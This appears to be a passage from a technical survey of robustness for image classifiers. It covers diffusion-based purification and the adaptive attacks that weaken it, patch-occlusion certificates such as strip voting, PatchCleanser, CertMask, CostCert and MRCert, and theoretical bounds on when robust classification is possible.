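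Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked pictures further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean picture rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Zhang and colleagues had proved for DiffSmooth that a purified picture lies near the original with high probability. The two results are compatible because the size of the neighbourhood in the theorem depends on the perturbation and the density of the data, and it can be larger than the perturbation.

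If the picture moves further away, the robustness must come from something else, and Liu and Wei find two sources. The first is compression. When they fix the random noise inside the diffusion model, nearby inputs end up close together, and a cloud of pictures shrinks from radius 1.0 to 0.24. This is a real gain, since it shrinks whatever the attacker added. The second source is the noise itself, which affects the output about 170 times as much as the attacker's perturbation does. An attack computed for one draw of the noise points in a poor direction for the next, and averaging the gradient over many draws doesn't fully correct this.

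DiffPure's published robustness has fallen as attacks have dealt with these difficulties. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, though the evaluations differ in other details.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original paper, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Two re-evaluations | 46.84% and 45.83% |
| Exact gradients, 50 purifications averaged (2026) | 42.75% |
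| Random noise held under control | 16.8% |

The 2026 figure comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). Computing an exact gradient means working back through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate calculations takes too much memory. The paper's attack stores only the intermediate images and recalculates each step when the gradient reaches it. The same attack reduced a version with discrete denoising steps to 35.29 per cent and a purifier based on a different kind of generative model to 6.08 per cent.

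Of the last two rows, the one with 42.75 per cent applies if the defender draws fresh noise that nobody can predict, and the one with 16.8 per cent applies if the noise is fixed or known. Fresh noise protects less when an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. A picture that fools the classifier on 30 per cent of draws has a 97 per cent chance of fooling it at least once in ten attempts.

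Evaluators still mistake weak defences for robust ones when their attacks use incomplete gradients. *TARO* (2026) re-examines CLIPure, which cleans an image by optimising it at test time. Changing the input image also changes how that optimisation proceeds, and the attack's gradient must include this effect. If the software leaves it out, the defence looks robust when it isn't.

These attacks do not invalidate the certificates obtained by combining purification with smoothing, which hold however poor the denoising is. *Beyond Classification* (2025) explains that the combined method scales the noisy picture by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, to match one of the noise levels the diffusion model learned. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.8. The certificates are consistent with the low accuracies above because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is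 larger than every radius in the CIFAR-10 comparison with DensePure.

Several papers from 2025 improve this approach. Hedayatnia and colleagues retrain the classifier that follows the denoiser, which raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points at radius 0.75 and by 3.8 points at radius 1. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* finds that extra denoising steps add randomness, which makes the votes vary more. Taking five votes per copy instead of one raises certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) addresses the slowness of diffusion-based certificates by training a model directly on the relation between noisy and clean images. For empirical robustness, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) observes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking, rely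 on adversarial training. The paper's own method uses diffusion models only during training, so they add no computation when the classifier is used.

### Why a scarf defeats these bounds

Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white is an ℓ2 change of 1, which exceeds both the average ABS bound of 0.690 and the 0.39 cap on the direct diffusion certificate. Smoothing with purification certifies larger radii, but they are far too small to cover the 25-pixel patch.

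The attack results for ABS look better, with 78 per cent of digits still classified correctly when attacks could change any 12 pixels. This result is empirical and applies to changes in only 1.5 per cent of the picture, whereas a scarf covers over 40 per cent of a face.

Squared error makes larger coverings a problem even without an attacker. Suppose the right person's model generates a face of even brightness 0.6, a rival's model generates one of 0.4, and a black scarf, with brightness 0, hides a fifth of the right person's face. The right model's error is zero on the visible part and 0.6 under the scarf, so its average squared error is 0.072. The rival's error is 0.2 on the visible part and 0.4 under the scarf, so its average is 0.064, and the classifier chooses the rival. With absolute error, the averages are 0.12 for the right model and 0.24 for the rival, so the classifier chooses correctly.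 Least squares failed in the same way in the five-pixel example, and a more expressive generator doesn't remove the problem.

The distance argument behind the ABS bound would also work with absolute errors. Changing one pixel would then change each distance by at most 1, so a gap of 40 between the two distances would guarantee that the classification survives any change to fewer than 20 pixels. Schott and colleagues give no such bound, and it would still depend on finding the closest rival picture.

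Liu and Wei find that diffusion models compress changes that make a picture look unnatural and largely preserve changes that keep it natural. Purification is unlikely to remove a scarf, because a photograph of someone wearing one looks natural.

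## Certificates for neural networks against occlusion

Certificates that limit the total size of a change gain nothing from the pixels that a scarf leaves visible. Patch certificates depend on those pixels. Their threat model lets an attacker pick one region anywhere in the picture, up to a known maximum size, and set the pixels inside it to any values. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the altered picture as

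$$x' = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot x'' ,$$

where $x$ is the original, $x''$ is any picture whatever, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $r$ is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it.

An opaque object changes only the pixels it hides, so its appearance is one possible choice of $x''$. A patch certificate therefore applies to any opaque object that fits inside the region, such as a sticker, a leaf or a thumb over the lens, whatever its colour and whether or not it was meant to fool the classifier. The usual test uses a square covering about 2 per cent of the image, or 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

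### A vote among strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, train a network to classify an image from one narrow vertical strip, with the rest blanked out. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and gives 32 strips, one starting at each column, with strips that run off the right edge continuing from the left. The network classifies every strip, and the class with the most votes wins.

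A patch of width $m$ touches a strip of width $s$ only if the strip starts inside the patch or in the $s - 1$ columns before it, so it touches at most $m + s - 1$ strips. For $m = 5$ and $s = 4$ that is 8. The attacker can change only the votes from those eight strips. Moving one vote from the winner to a rival cuts the lead by two, so the lead can fall by at most 16, and the prediction cannot change if the lead is above 16.

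Suppose the vote is 25 to 7. The worst patch turns it into 17 to 15 and the label stands. If the vote is 23 to 9, the worst patch makes it 15 to 17 and the label may switch. (At a lead of exactly 16, the worst case is a tie, and the tie-breaking rule decides.)

The second picture may still be safe, because the calculation assumes that all eight touched strips had voted for the winner. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several later methods that check each position of the patch separately. If the nine rival votes are spread evenly across the picture, any eight neighbouring strips include at least two of them. The attacker can then convert only six votes, so the winner stays ahead by 17 to 15.

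Strip voting, unlike Gaussian smoothing, needs no random sampling, because the network can classify all the strips. The certificate therefore has no chance of error, and it takes 32 evaluations. Exact counting also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven points over a sampled version of the same vote. Levine and Feizi let the network abstain when a strip holds too little evidence. Abstaining raised certified accuracy on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black, from 22 to 53 per cent.

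In 2020, the method certified 57.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images against a 5 by 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8 per cent. On ImageNet, it certified 13.9 per cent against a 42 by 42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6 per cent. Better networks have since helped. Using a vision transformer, Zhou, Wang and colleagues certify 41.0 per cent of ImageNet images against a 32 by 32 patch, with a clean accuracy of 70.3 per cent.

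The proof uses only the patch's width, not its height. The CIFAR-10 certificate therefore also covers a lamp post that is five pixels wide and runs from top to bottom, even though the post hides 16 per cent of the picture. The certificate does not cover a bar five pixels high that runs from side to side, because the bar touches every vertical strip. If the strips were horizontal, the certificate would cover the bar but not the lamp post.

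### Hiding the patch with two masks

Strip voting loses so much clean accuracy because each strip contains very little of the image. PatchCleanser masks only a small part of the image and leaves the rest visible, and it works with any classifier.

The defence needs a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. Let the masks be $w$ pixels wide and start every $t$ pixels. A patch at most $w - t + 1$ pixels wide then always fits inside some mask, because if it extends past the right edge of one mask, it starts no further left than the next mask. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224 by 224 photograph, with six mask positions in each direction, the formula of Xiang and colleagues gives $t = 33$ and $w = 64$. Each of the 36 masks hides 8 per cent of the photograph.

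Under the mask that covers the patch, the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean photograph under that mask, so the attacker cannot change its answer. But the defence doesn't know which mask this is, and the attacker may influence the classifier's answers under the other 35.

If all 36 answers agree, PatchCleanser outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every mask in the set on top of it in turn. If the label stays the same under every added mask, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If no label passes this test, it outputs the most common answer from the first round.

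Suppose one mask gives "dog", one gives "fox" and 34 give "cat". In the second round for "fox", one of the added masks covers the patch and the answer changes to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox". In the second round for "dog", the first mask already covers the patch and every answer is "dog", so the defence outputs "dog".

If the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks, the theorem guarantees that the defence returns the right label whatever the patch contains. The first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the right label. The defence would fall back on a wrong majority label only if the right label was in the minority and failed the second round. That can't happen, because once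 the first mask covers the patch, the classifier gives the right label under any second mask.

Checking the assumption takes 666 evaluations, 36 with a single mask and 630 with two different masks. Classifying an ordinary photograph usually takes only the 36 single-mask evaluations.

In 2021, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 62.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, with a clean accuracy of 83.9 per cent. The classifier has to recognise a photograph when two masks hide up to 16 per cent of it, eight times the area of the patch. More closely spaced masks could be smaller, but the number of pairs to check would grow roughly with the square of the number of masks.

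### Saving the second round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops PatchCleanser's second round of masking. It places the masks so that at least $k$ of them cover the patch, usually with $k = 6$. If the predictions on the masked images all agree, CertMask outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs a class that appears exactly $k$ times or, if there is none, the most common class. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet for a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent, it reports 96.4 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent.

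The paper doesn't give the proof these figures need. Its theorems establish how many masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose six masks cover the patch, and those six masked pictures give the right label, "dog". The attacker could design the patch so that one more masked picture gives "dog", six give "cat" and all the others give "fox". Then "dog" appears seven times and "cat" exactly six, so the rule outputs "cat". Perhaps no real patch could control the answers this precisely, but a certificate has to rule it out, as PatchCleanser's second round does.

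One of the paper's results also suggests that the number of covering masks isn't what matters. A variant of CertMask that uses the same set of masks six times has ImageNet accuracies of 82.0 per cent clean and 78.6 per cent certified for a patch of 3 per cent, the same as when each mask is used once. The accuracies must be identical because a deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same masked picture.

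The time saved also depends on the masks. According to Lyu and colleagues' formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with their 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 evaluations.

### Keeping the right answer in the top five

A shopping app that identifies a product from a photograph may show five guesses, and it works well enough if one of them is right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues certify this weaker property with a method called CostCert.

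Earlier methods compare the true class with each rival separately, so they count the same attacker-controlled votes against every rival. In an example from the paper, 17 strips give nine votes to "panda", four to "dog" and four to "cat". A patch touches three of the strips that voted "panda", leaving 6, 4 and 4 untouched votes. With the attacker's three votes, either "dog" or "cat" could reach seven, so the separate comparisons guarantee "panda" only third place. But the attacker would need four votes to bring both rivals level with "panda", two for each, and has only three, so "panda" must stay in the top two.

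For a 32-pixel patch, CostCert proves that the true class stays in the top five for 66.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 52.1 per cent for separate comparisons on the same votes.

The difference is greater for large patches. A patch 96 pixels wide covers 18 per cent of the picture and touches 114 of the 224 strips used in these tests. This gives the attacker a majority of the votes, which is always enough to take first place, so no vote of this kind can certify the top label. But a unanimous winner keeps the 110 votes from the untouched strips. To push it out of the top five, the attacker would have to raise five rivals to 110 votes each, which takes 550. At this size CostCert still certifies between 29.9 and 57.3 per cent of images, depending on the dataset and on whether the guarantee is for the top five or the top ten labels. PatchGuard, the strongest earlier method in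 the comparison, certifies none.

### Proving something about the picture that arrives

Researchers compute all these certificates from the clean pictures and true labels in a test set. When the classifier is in use, the true label is unknown and the camera's picture may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues use certified accuracy to estimate how often the defence will withstand an attack, but they do not guarantee the result for any individual picture in use.

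Detecting an attack is a weaker goal than recovering the right label. A detector raises an alarm if any single mask changes the label. Its certificate proves that a patch cannot change the label of a certified picture without setting off the alarm. An attacker who can set off the alarm at will can also stop the system from working, which matters in a car without a human driver to take over.

A defence can certify a received picture without the clean original because if the received picture is one patch away from the original, the original is also one patch away from the received picture. So if the defence provably gives the same label to every picture one patch away from the received one, it gives that label to the original too. Strip voting can provide such a proof. For example, if the vote on a received CIFAR-10 picture is 25 to 7, the defence gives the clean original the same label.

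It is much harder to guarantee in advance that this proof will be available after any attack. The attack can reduce the lead by 16, and the received picture must still have a lead above 16. The clean picture would therefore need a lead above 32, which is impossible with only 32 strips.

Masking defences can output the right label for an attacked picture without being able to prove to the user that it is right. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, consider the natural version of PatchCleanser's test for certifying a received picture, which requires every two-mask answer to match the answer without masks. If the clean picture passes this test and a patch then changes the classifier's unmasked answer, the altered picture must fail it, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser still outputs the right label in this case.

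MRCert fixes this by using up to four masks. It first checks whether the label predicted without masks stays the same under every pair of masks, as it should on a clean picture. If not, it looks for one mask under which the label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and outputs that label. It issues a certificate for the altered picture if the label under some mask stays the same when any three more are added. The extra masks are needed because applying one more patch to an already altered picture can leave it with two.

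Zhou, Wei and colleagues attacked 500 photographs from each dataset. Among the attacked ImageNet photographs that were misclassified without masking, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1 per cent with 16-pixel patches and 24.8 per cent with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them, as expected from the argument above.

The table gives percentages for ImageNet with a 32 by 32 patch. "Round trip" means that the clean picture and every version of it with one patch can receive a certificate.

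| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Property certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, vision transformer | 70.3 | 41.0 | Right label |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 | Right label |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | Right label |
| CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 | Right label, but the proof is incomplete |
| CostCert | 87.7 (top five) | 66.4 | Right label in the top five |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | Right label |
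| MRCert | 81.3 | 15.6 | Right label, round trip |

The round-trip figure is far higher on easier tasks. It reaches 66.7 per cent on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and 28.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to the same size.

As with other certificates, the certified label is wrong if the defence misclassifies the clean picture.

### Altered pixels that are not neighbours

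Dead pixels in a sensor can lie anywhere, and no small mask covers them all. A method that Levine and Feizi published shortly before strip voting handles this case. It classifies many copies of the picture, each showing only $k$ randomly chosen pixels, and takes a vote. If an attacker alters $\rho$ of the picture's $n$ pixels, the chance that a copy shows at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

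The label is safe if the winner's share of the vote exceeds $\tfrac12 + \Delta$.

On MNIST, the largest typical certificates came from showing the classifier 45 of the 784 pixels at a time. With five altered pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.26, so the winning class needs 76 per cent of the vote. With 12, $\Delta$ exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. The limit is therefore 11 pixels, or 1.4 per cent of the image. SRC tolerated far more corrupted pixels, but no attacker had chosen them. Because there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels from 784, the vote has to be estimated by random sampling, which gives the certificate a small chance of error.

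This certificate also covers a patch, since a patch is a set of altered pixels, but it does not take advantage of the fact that those pixels are adjacent. In an 8 by 8 picture with a 3 by 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46 per cent of the time, while a randomly placed 2 by 2 block overlaps it only 25 per cent of the time.

### Verifying the network itself

The defences above add masking and voting to a classifier. Formal verification checks whether the network alone keeps its label under a given type of occlusion.

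The first patch certificate, published by Chiang and colleagues in 2020, uses interval arithmetic. For each possible position of the patch, it allows every pixel under the patch to take any value from black to white and propagates these ranges through the network. Levine and Feizi report that the method certified 60.4 per cent of MNIST digits against a 5 by 5 patch, compared with 52.4 per cent for strip voting. On CIFAR-10 it certified 30.3 per cent of images, and clean accuracy fell to 47.8 per cent. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

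A verifier can prove more if it considers only the occlusions that might actually occur. The earlier network with two pixels and two ReLU units has a score of 0.3 at (0.6, 0.4). It has no patch certificate there against an object that covers one pixel and may have any brightness, because blacking out the second pixel lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the label. But if the object's brightness $v$ exceeds 0.25, the score stays positive whichever pixel it covers, so the label provably cannot change.

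A shadow over the whole picture falls outside every patch threat model because it alters all the pixels, but it can be simple to verify. If the shadow dims both pixels in a two-pixel example by the same share $t$, the score is $0.3 - 0.8t$. The score stays positive, and the label is safe, for any shadow weaker than 37.5 per cent. *OccRob* (2023) applies exact verification to occlusion by encoding the occlusion as part of the network, which an existing verifier can then check. Exact verification requires so much computation that this approach is still limited to fairly small networks, and the proof covers only the occlusions that were encoded.

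### Where the assumptions give way

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and methods differ in what happens when that assumption is wrong. PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks start at pixels 0, 33 and so on. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel past the right edge of the first mask and one pixel past the left edge of the second. No mask covers the whole patch, so the theorem no longer applies. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), PatchGuard has no robustness against patches even slightly larger than the size it was set for.

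Strip voting degrades more slowly as the patch widens, because a wider patch only requires a larger lead in the vote. No patch up to 12 pixels wide can overturn a unanimous vote on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi found that certified accuracy stayed high for 9-by-9 patches. They also found that the best strip width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network works for many patch sizes.

Two separate patches are much harder to certify against than one. Two 5 by 5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 strips, and then no lead is large enough for a certificate. PatchCleanser can use pairs of masks instead of single ones, but the classifier must then be right under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks there are 66,711 such combinations, counting those that repeat a mask. MRCert's round-trip condition is the same, so the 15.6 per cent in the table shows how few ImageNet photographs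 meet it at this size. Zhou, Wei and colleagues report that neither of the defences they compared with MRCert certified any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together hide 9 per cent of the picture.

The guarantee covers tinted glass and small shadows that stay inside the region, because the threat model allows any pixel values there. The proof fails when the effect spreads beyond the region. If a branch hides one corner of a road sign and shades the rest, for example, it alters every strip. Levine and Feizi tested strip voting against faint changes to the whole picture, which the guarantee does not cover, and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

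A photograph may already contain an obstruction that isn't an attack, such as a lamp post hiding a bicycle's front wheel. A certificate computed on that photograph covers one further patch, such as a sticker on the frame. The guarantee extends to the unobstructed view only if the post fits within the assumed region. If the post has already caused a misclassification, the certificate may only guarantee that the wrong label won't change.

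The certified areas are much smaller than the areas covered in the SRC experiments, where blocks hid up to half of the face and scarves hid more than 40 per cent. A square that covers 40 per cent of a 224 by 224 photograph is 142 pixels wide. With six positions in each direction, PatchCleanser would need masks 155 pixels wide. Two of these masks in opposite corners hide 81 per cent of the photograph. The classifier would have to identify the object from the other two corners.

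## When the data allow a robust classifier at all

Suppose an opaque card covers the left half of a handwritten digit, leaving visible the two bulging strokes that a 3 and an 8 share. If both digits are equally likely, every classifier is wrong half the time on this picture, because the card hides the only difference between them. If 8s were nine times as common, answering "8" would be right 90 per cent of the time but would mislabel every 3 covered this way.

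*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives the general condition. Each clean picture has a set of pictures that the threat model lets an attacker turn it into. A classifier can withstand every allowed alteration only if sets from different classes never overlap. If the sets for a 3 and an 8 share a picture, the attacker can turn either digit into that picture, and the classifier will be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

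If the threat model allows changes of size up to $\beta$, pictures of different classes must be more than $2\beta$ apart for a classifier to withstand every such change. Otherwise, an attacker could move two of them to the same point between them. For example, the five-pixel pictures A = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) differ at four pixels. Changing two pixels of either one can give (1, 1, 1, 4, 5), so no classifier can withstand every two-pixel change to both. If only one pixel can change, choosing the picture with fewer mismatched pixels always works. SRC mistook (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is A with one pixel changed, for B, so that failure was due to the method rather than the data.

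The condition from Bhagoji and colleagues also applies to occlusion, which they don't treat. An attacker who can paint one patch could erase the upper left stroke of the 8 or add the lower left stroke to the 3, and both changes give the same picture. Two pictures are therefore confusable if they match everywhere outside two patches, one for each picture. This explains why PatchCleanser has to test pairs of masks. But its masks are larger than the patch, so its condition is stricter than the data require.

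### Classes that fill the space

In 2018, several groups argued that adversarial examples are inevitable even for classes that people never confuse. Gilmer and colleagues studied artificial data on two concentric spheres, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi studied images that a generative model makes from random Gaussian vectors. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a version of this claim for images with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, treating each image as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube.

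The argument requires the pictures of the class to be spread out, with a probability density at most $U$ times the uniform density everywhere on the cube. The classifier must also give that class's label to at most half of the cube's volume, a condition that at most one class can violate.

The rest is geometry. An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a region grows when it takes in all points within a distance $\varepsilon$. In a high-dimensional cube, a region that fills half the volume grows to fill nearly all of it after a short expansion. The other labels fill at least half the cube, so nearly every point is close to one of them. The points farther than $\varepsilon$ from any other label have a volume of at most $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used for smoothing, and at most $U$ times this share of the class's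 pictures can lie there. A random picture of the class is therefore misclassified, or within ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of another label, with probability at least

$$1 - U\left(1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

For $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 99.4 per cent, whatever the number of pixels. Two random points in the cube of 224 by 224 colour pictures are typically about 158 apart, so a change of 1 is tiny. (The paper also gives a simplified formula with $\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)$, but the exponent should be $-\pi\varepsilon^2$.)

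For an attacker who may change any $k$ pixels, the corresponding probability is at least $1 - 2U\exp(-k^2/n)$. With $n = 10{,}000$ pixels and $U = 1$, changing 300 pixels is enough for 99.98 per cent of pictures. The attacker can choose pixels anywhere in the picture, so the result does not apply to a single patch.

The weak premise is that the data are spread out. If photographs were uniformly distributed over the cube, no classifier could be both correct and robust at radius 1 on more than 0.6 per cent of them, except possibly in one class, but randomized smoothing certifies 52.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs at that radius. Even a small departure from uniformity matters in high dimensions. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 picture is confined to nine tenths of its range, $U$ is about $10^{36}$, and the formula guarantees nothing for attacks smaller than about 5.

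But a vacuous bound does not prove that a robust classifier exists. If all the classes fill that smaller cube, the theorem still applies inside it, with distances only 10 per cent shorter.

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph produces copies with the spread that photographs themselves lack. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among sets of equal probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when enlarged by a fixed distance. If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.5$, at least half of the copies therefore lie within a distance of 1.16 of an error. This result needs no assumption about photographs, but it applies to the noisy copies, not the original picture.

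Other proofs make different assumptions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several that start from the region where an imperfect classifier errs and bound how many inputs lie near it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to networks with random weights. That result does not cover the trained classifiers people use, because their weights are far from random.

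Shafahi and colleagues also show that having more pixels does not in itself make robust classification harder. Suppose each pixel of a handwritten digit is replaced by a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. All ℓ2 distances grow by a factor of $b$, and so does the attack size needed to defeat every possible classifier. Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the weakness must come from the training. This argument is separate from the dimension limits of smoothing, which concern one way of proving certificates.

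### Classes on small, separate sets

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, use the inevitability argument in reverse to show what robustness requires of the data. They prove that if a classifier withstands ℓ2 changes of size $\varepsilon$ with error at most $\delta$, then at least one class has a share $1 - \delta$ of its pictures in a set of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ depends on the classifier. This is because a picture that withstands such changes must lie deeper than $\varepsilon$ inside the region with its label, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, shrinking a ball's radius by a tenth in 784 dimensions leaves about $10^{-36}$ of its volume.

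People recognise photographs after small changes, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are concentrated in this way. They do not measure the concentration, and the inference depends on how robust human vision is.

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes may concentrate on the same set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have all but a share $\delta$ of its pictures in its own set, and at most a share $\gamma$ within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. A classifier that gives each class's label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of that class's set, except where these regions overlap, then has an error under attack of at most $\delta + \gamma$.

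In one example, every 10,000-pixel picture is either "dark", with all pixels between 0 and 0.1, or "light", with all pixels between 0.9 and 1. The density bound $U$ is $10^{10{,}000}$, so the inevitability theorem does not rule out a robust classifier. Comparing the average brightness with 0.5 gives the right label after any ℓ2 change below 40, and a majority vote of the pixels does so after arbitrary changes to any 4,999 of them. Adding pixels makes these classes easier to separate.

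The existence theorem does not generally show how to find the classifier. Pal and colleagues construct one for data near a union of low-dimensional subspaces, the model SRC is based on. Their classifier takes the training pictures as the columns of $S$ and, for an input $x$, finds the coefficients $c$ that minimise the Lasso objective $\|c\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x - Sc\|_2^2$.

The solution has a companion vector $d$, the closest vector to $\lambda x$ whose inner product with every training picture lies between −1 and 1. The vectors within these bounds form a solid with flat faces. The classifier takes a majority vote among the training pictures whose inner product with $d$ is exactly 1 or −1. These pictures are the same for all inputs whose $d$ lies on the same face, so those inputs get the same label.

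Suppose the training pictures are (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other, $\lambda$ is 2, and the input is (0.9, 0.2). Then $\lambda x$ is (1.8, 0.4), the closest permitted vector is (1, 0.4), and only the first training picture contributes to the prediction. The same holds for every input whose first pixel is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball around the input that fits inside this region has radius 0.3, but the region also allows any brightening of the first pixel. Such a certificate can cover a large change along a class's own subspace, such as stronger light on the same face. In the example, it does not cover an object that sets the second pixel to 1.

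Pal and colleagues tested the subspace classifier on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, using only attacks inside its certified region. Attacks of size about 0.4 reduced a smoothed network's accuracy to below 10 per cent, the level of guessing, while the subspace classifier kept its labels. The test was bound to favour the subspace classifier, because its certificate guarantees that no attack in that region changes its labels. Smoothing covers some changes that the subspace certificate does not, and they present the two methods as complementary.

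Reconstruction methods can have guarantees for the same geometric reason. SRC needs each person's clean pictures to lie near a small set that is distinct from everyone else's, and the distance between these sets limits how much damage any method can repair. Two unit-length faces with an inner product of 0.9 are only 0.45 apart, so no classifier can withstand every ℓ2 change of 0.23 to both. But the same faces may differ at nearly every pixel, in which case the limit for arbitrary changes to individual pixels is almost half of the pixels. Methods can recover from random damage to more than half, because random damage rarely makes one face resemble another.

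*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) extends the theory to an attacker who can set any $k$ of an image's $n$ pixels to any values. If a classifier is robust to this attacker, at least one class must lie mostly in a set of volume at most $C\exp(-k^2/n)$. This requirement is weak when $k$ is small. With 13 of 784 pixels, for example, the exponential factor is 0.81, so the set need not be small.

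That paper's classifier, Box-NN, is more useful. It learns a collection of boxes, each with a label and an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from a picture to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and Box-NN gives the picture the label of the nearest box. By the same argument as for ABS, if the nearest box is at distance 10 and the nearest box with a different label is at 40, changing fewer than 15 pixels cannot change the label.

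Box-NN certified at least half of the MNIST test digits against changes to 13 pixels. By the same measure, the random-pixel vote of Levine and Feizi reached 8 pixels, or 10 with a tighter analysis, and the best deterministic vote reached 12. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, Box-NN reached 22 and the random-pixel vote reached 16. Box-NN did worse than some other methods against attacks that change very few pixels, and Pal and colleagues found the boxes hard to learn on more complicated datasets.

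### Counting the pictures that must be confused

Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve under attack. Suppose we have 100 pictures of 3s and 100 of 7s, and we link a 3 to a 7 whenever an attacker could turn them into the same picture. We then form as many linked pairs as possible, using each picture at most once. Any classifier must get at least one picture in each pair wrong under attack, so if 30 pairs are possible, it makes at least 30 errors on the 200 pictures, or 15 per cent.

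For two equally common classes, the general formula is

$$\text{minimum error} = \tfrac12(1 - T),$$

where $T$ is the optimal-transport cost, the smallest possible share of unlinked pairs when every 3 has a 7 as its partner. In the example $T$ is 0.7. The bound is exact, because some classifier achieves it, though the proof doesn't restrict that classifier to a practical form.

The bound was computed for classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. For an ℓ2 attack of size $\beta$, images were linked if they were at most $2\beta$ apart. Networks trained on attacked images and tested with PGD had errors above the bound, and the gap widened as the attacks grew. Training no longer converged beyond attack sizes of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

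For ℓ∞ attacks, the minimum error was almost always zero until the attack size reached 0.5. At that size an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so the minimum error is 50 per cent.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances directly in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

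| Dataset | A test and a training image | Two training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

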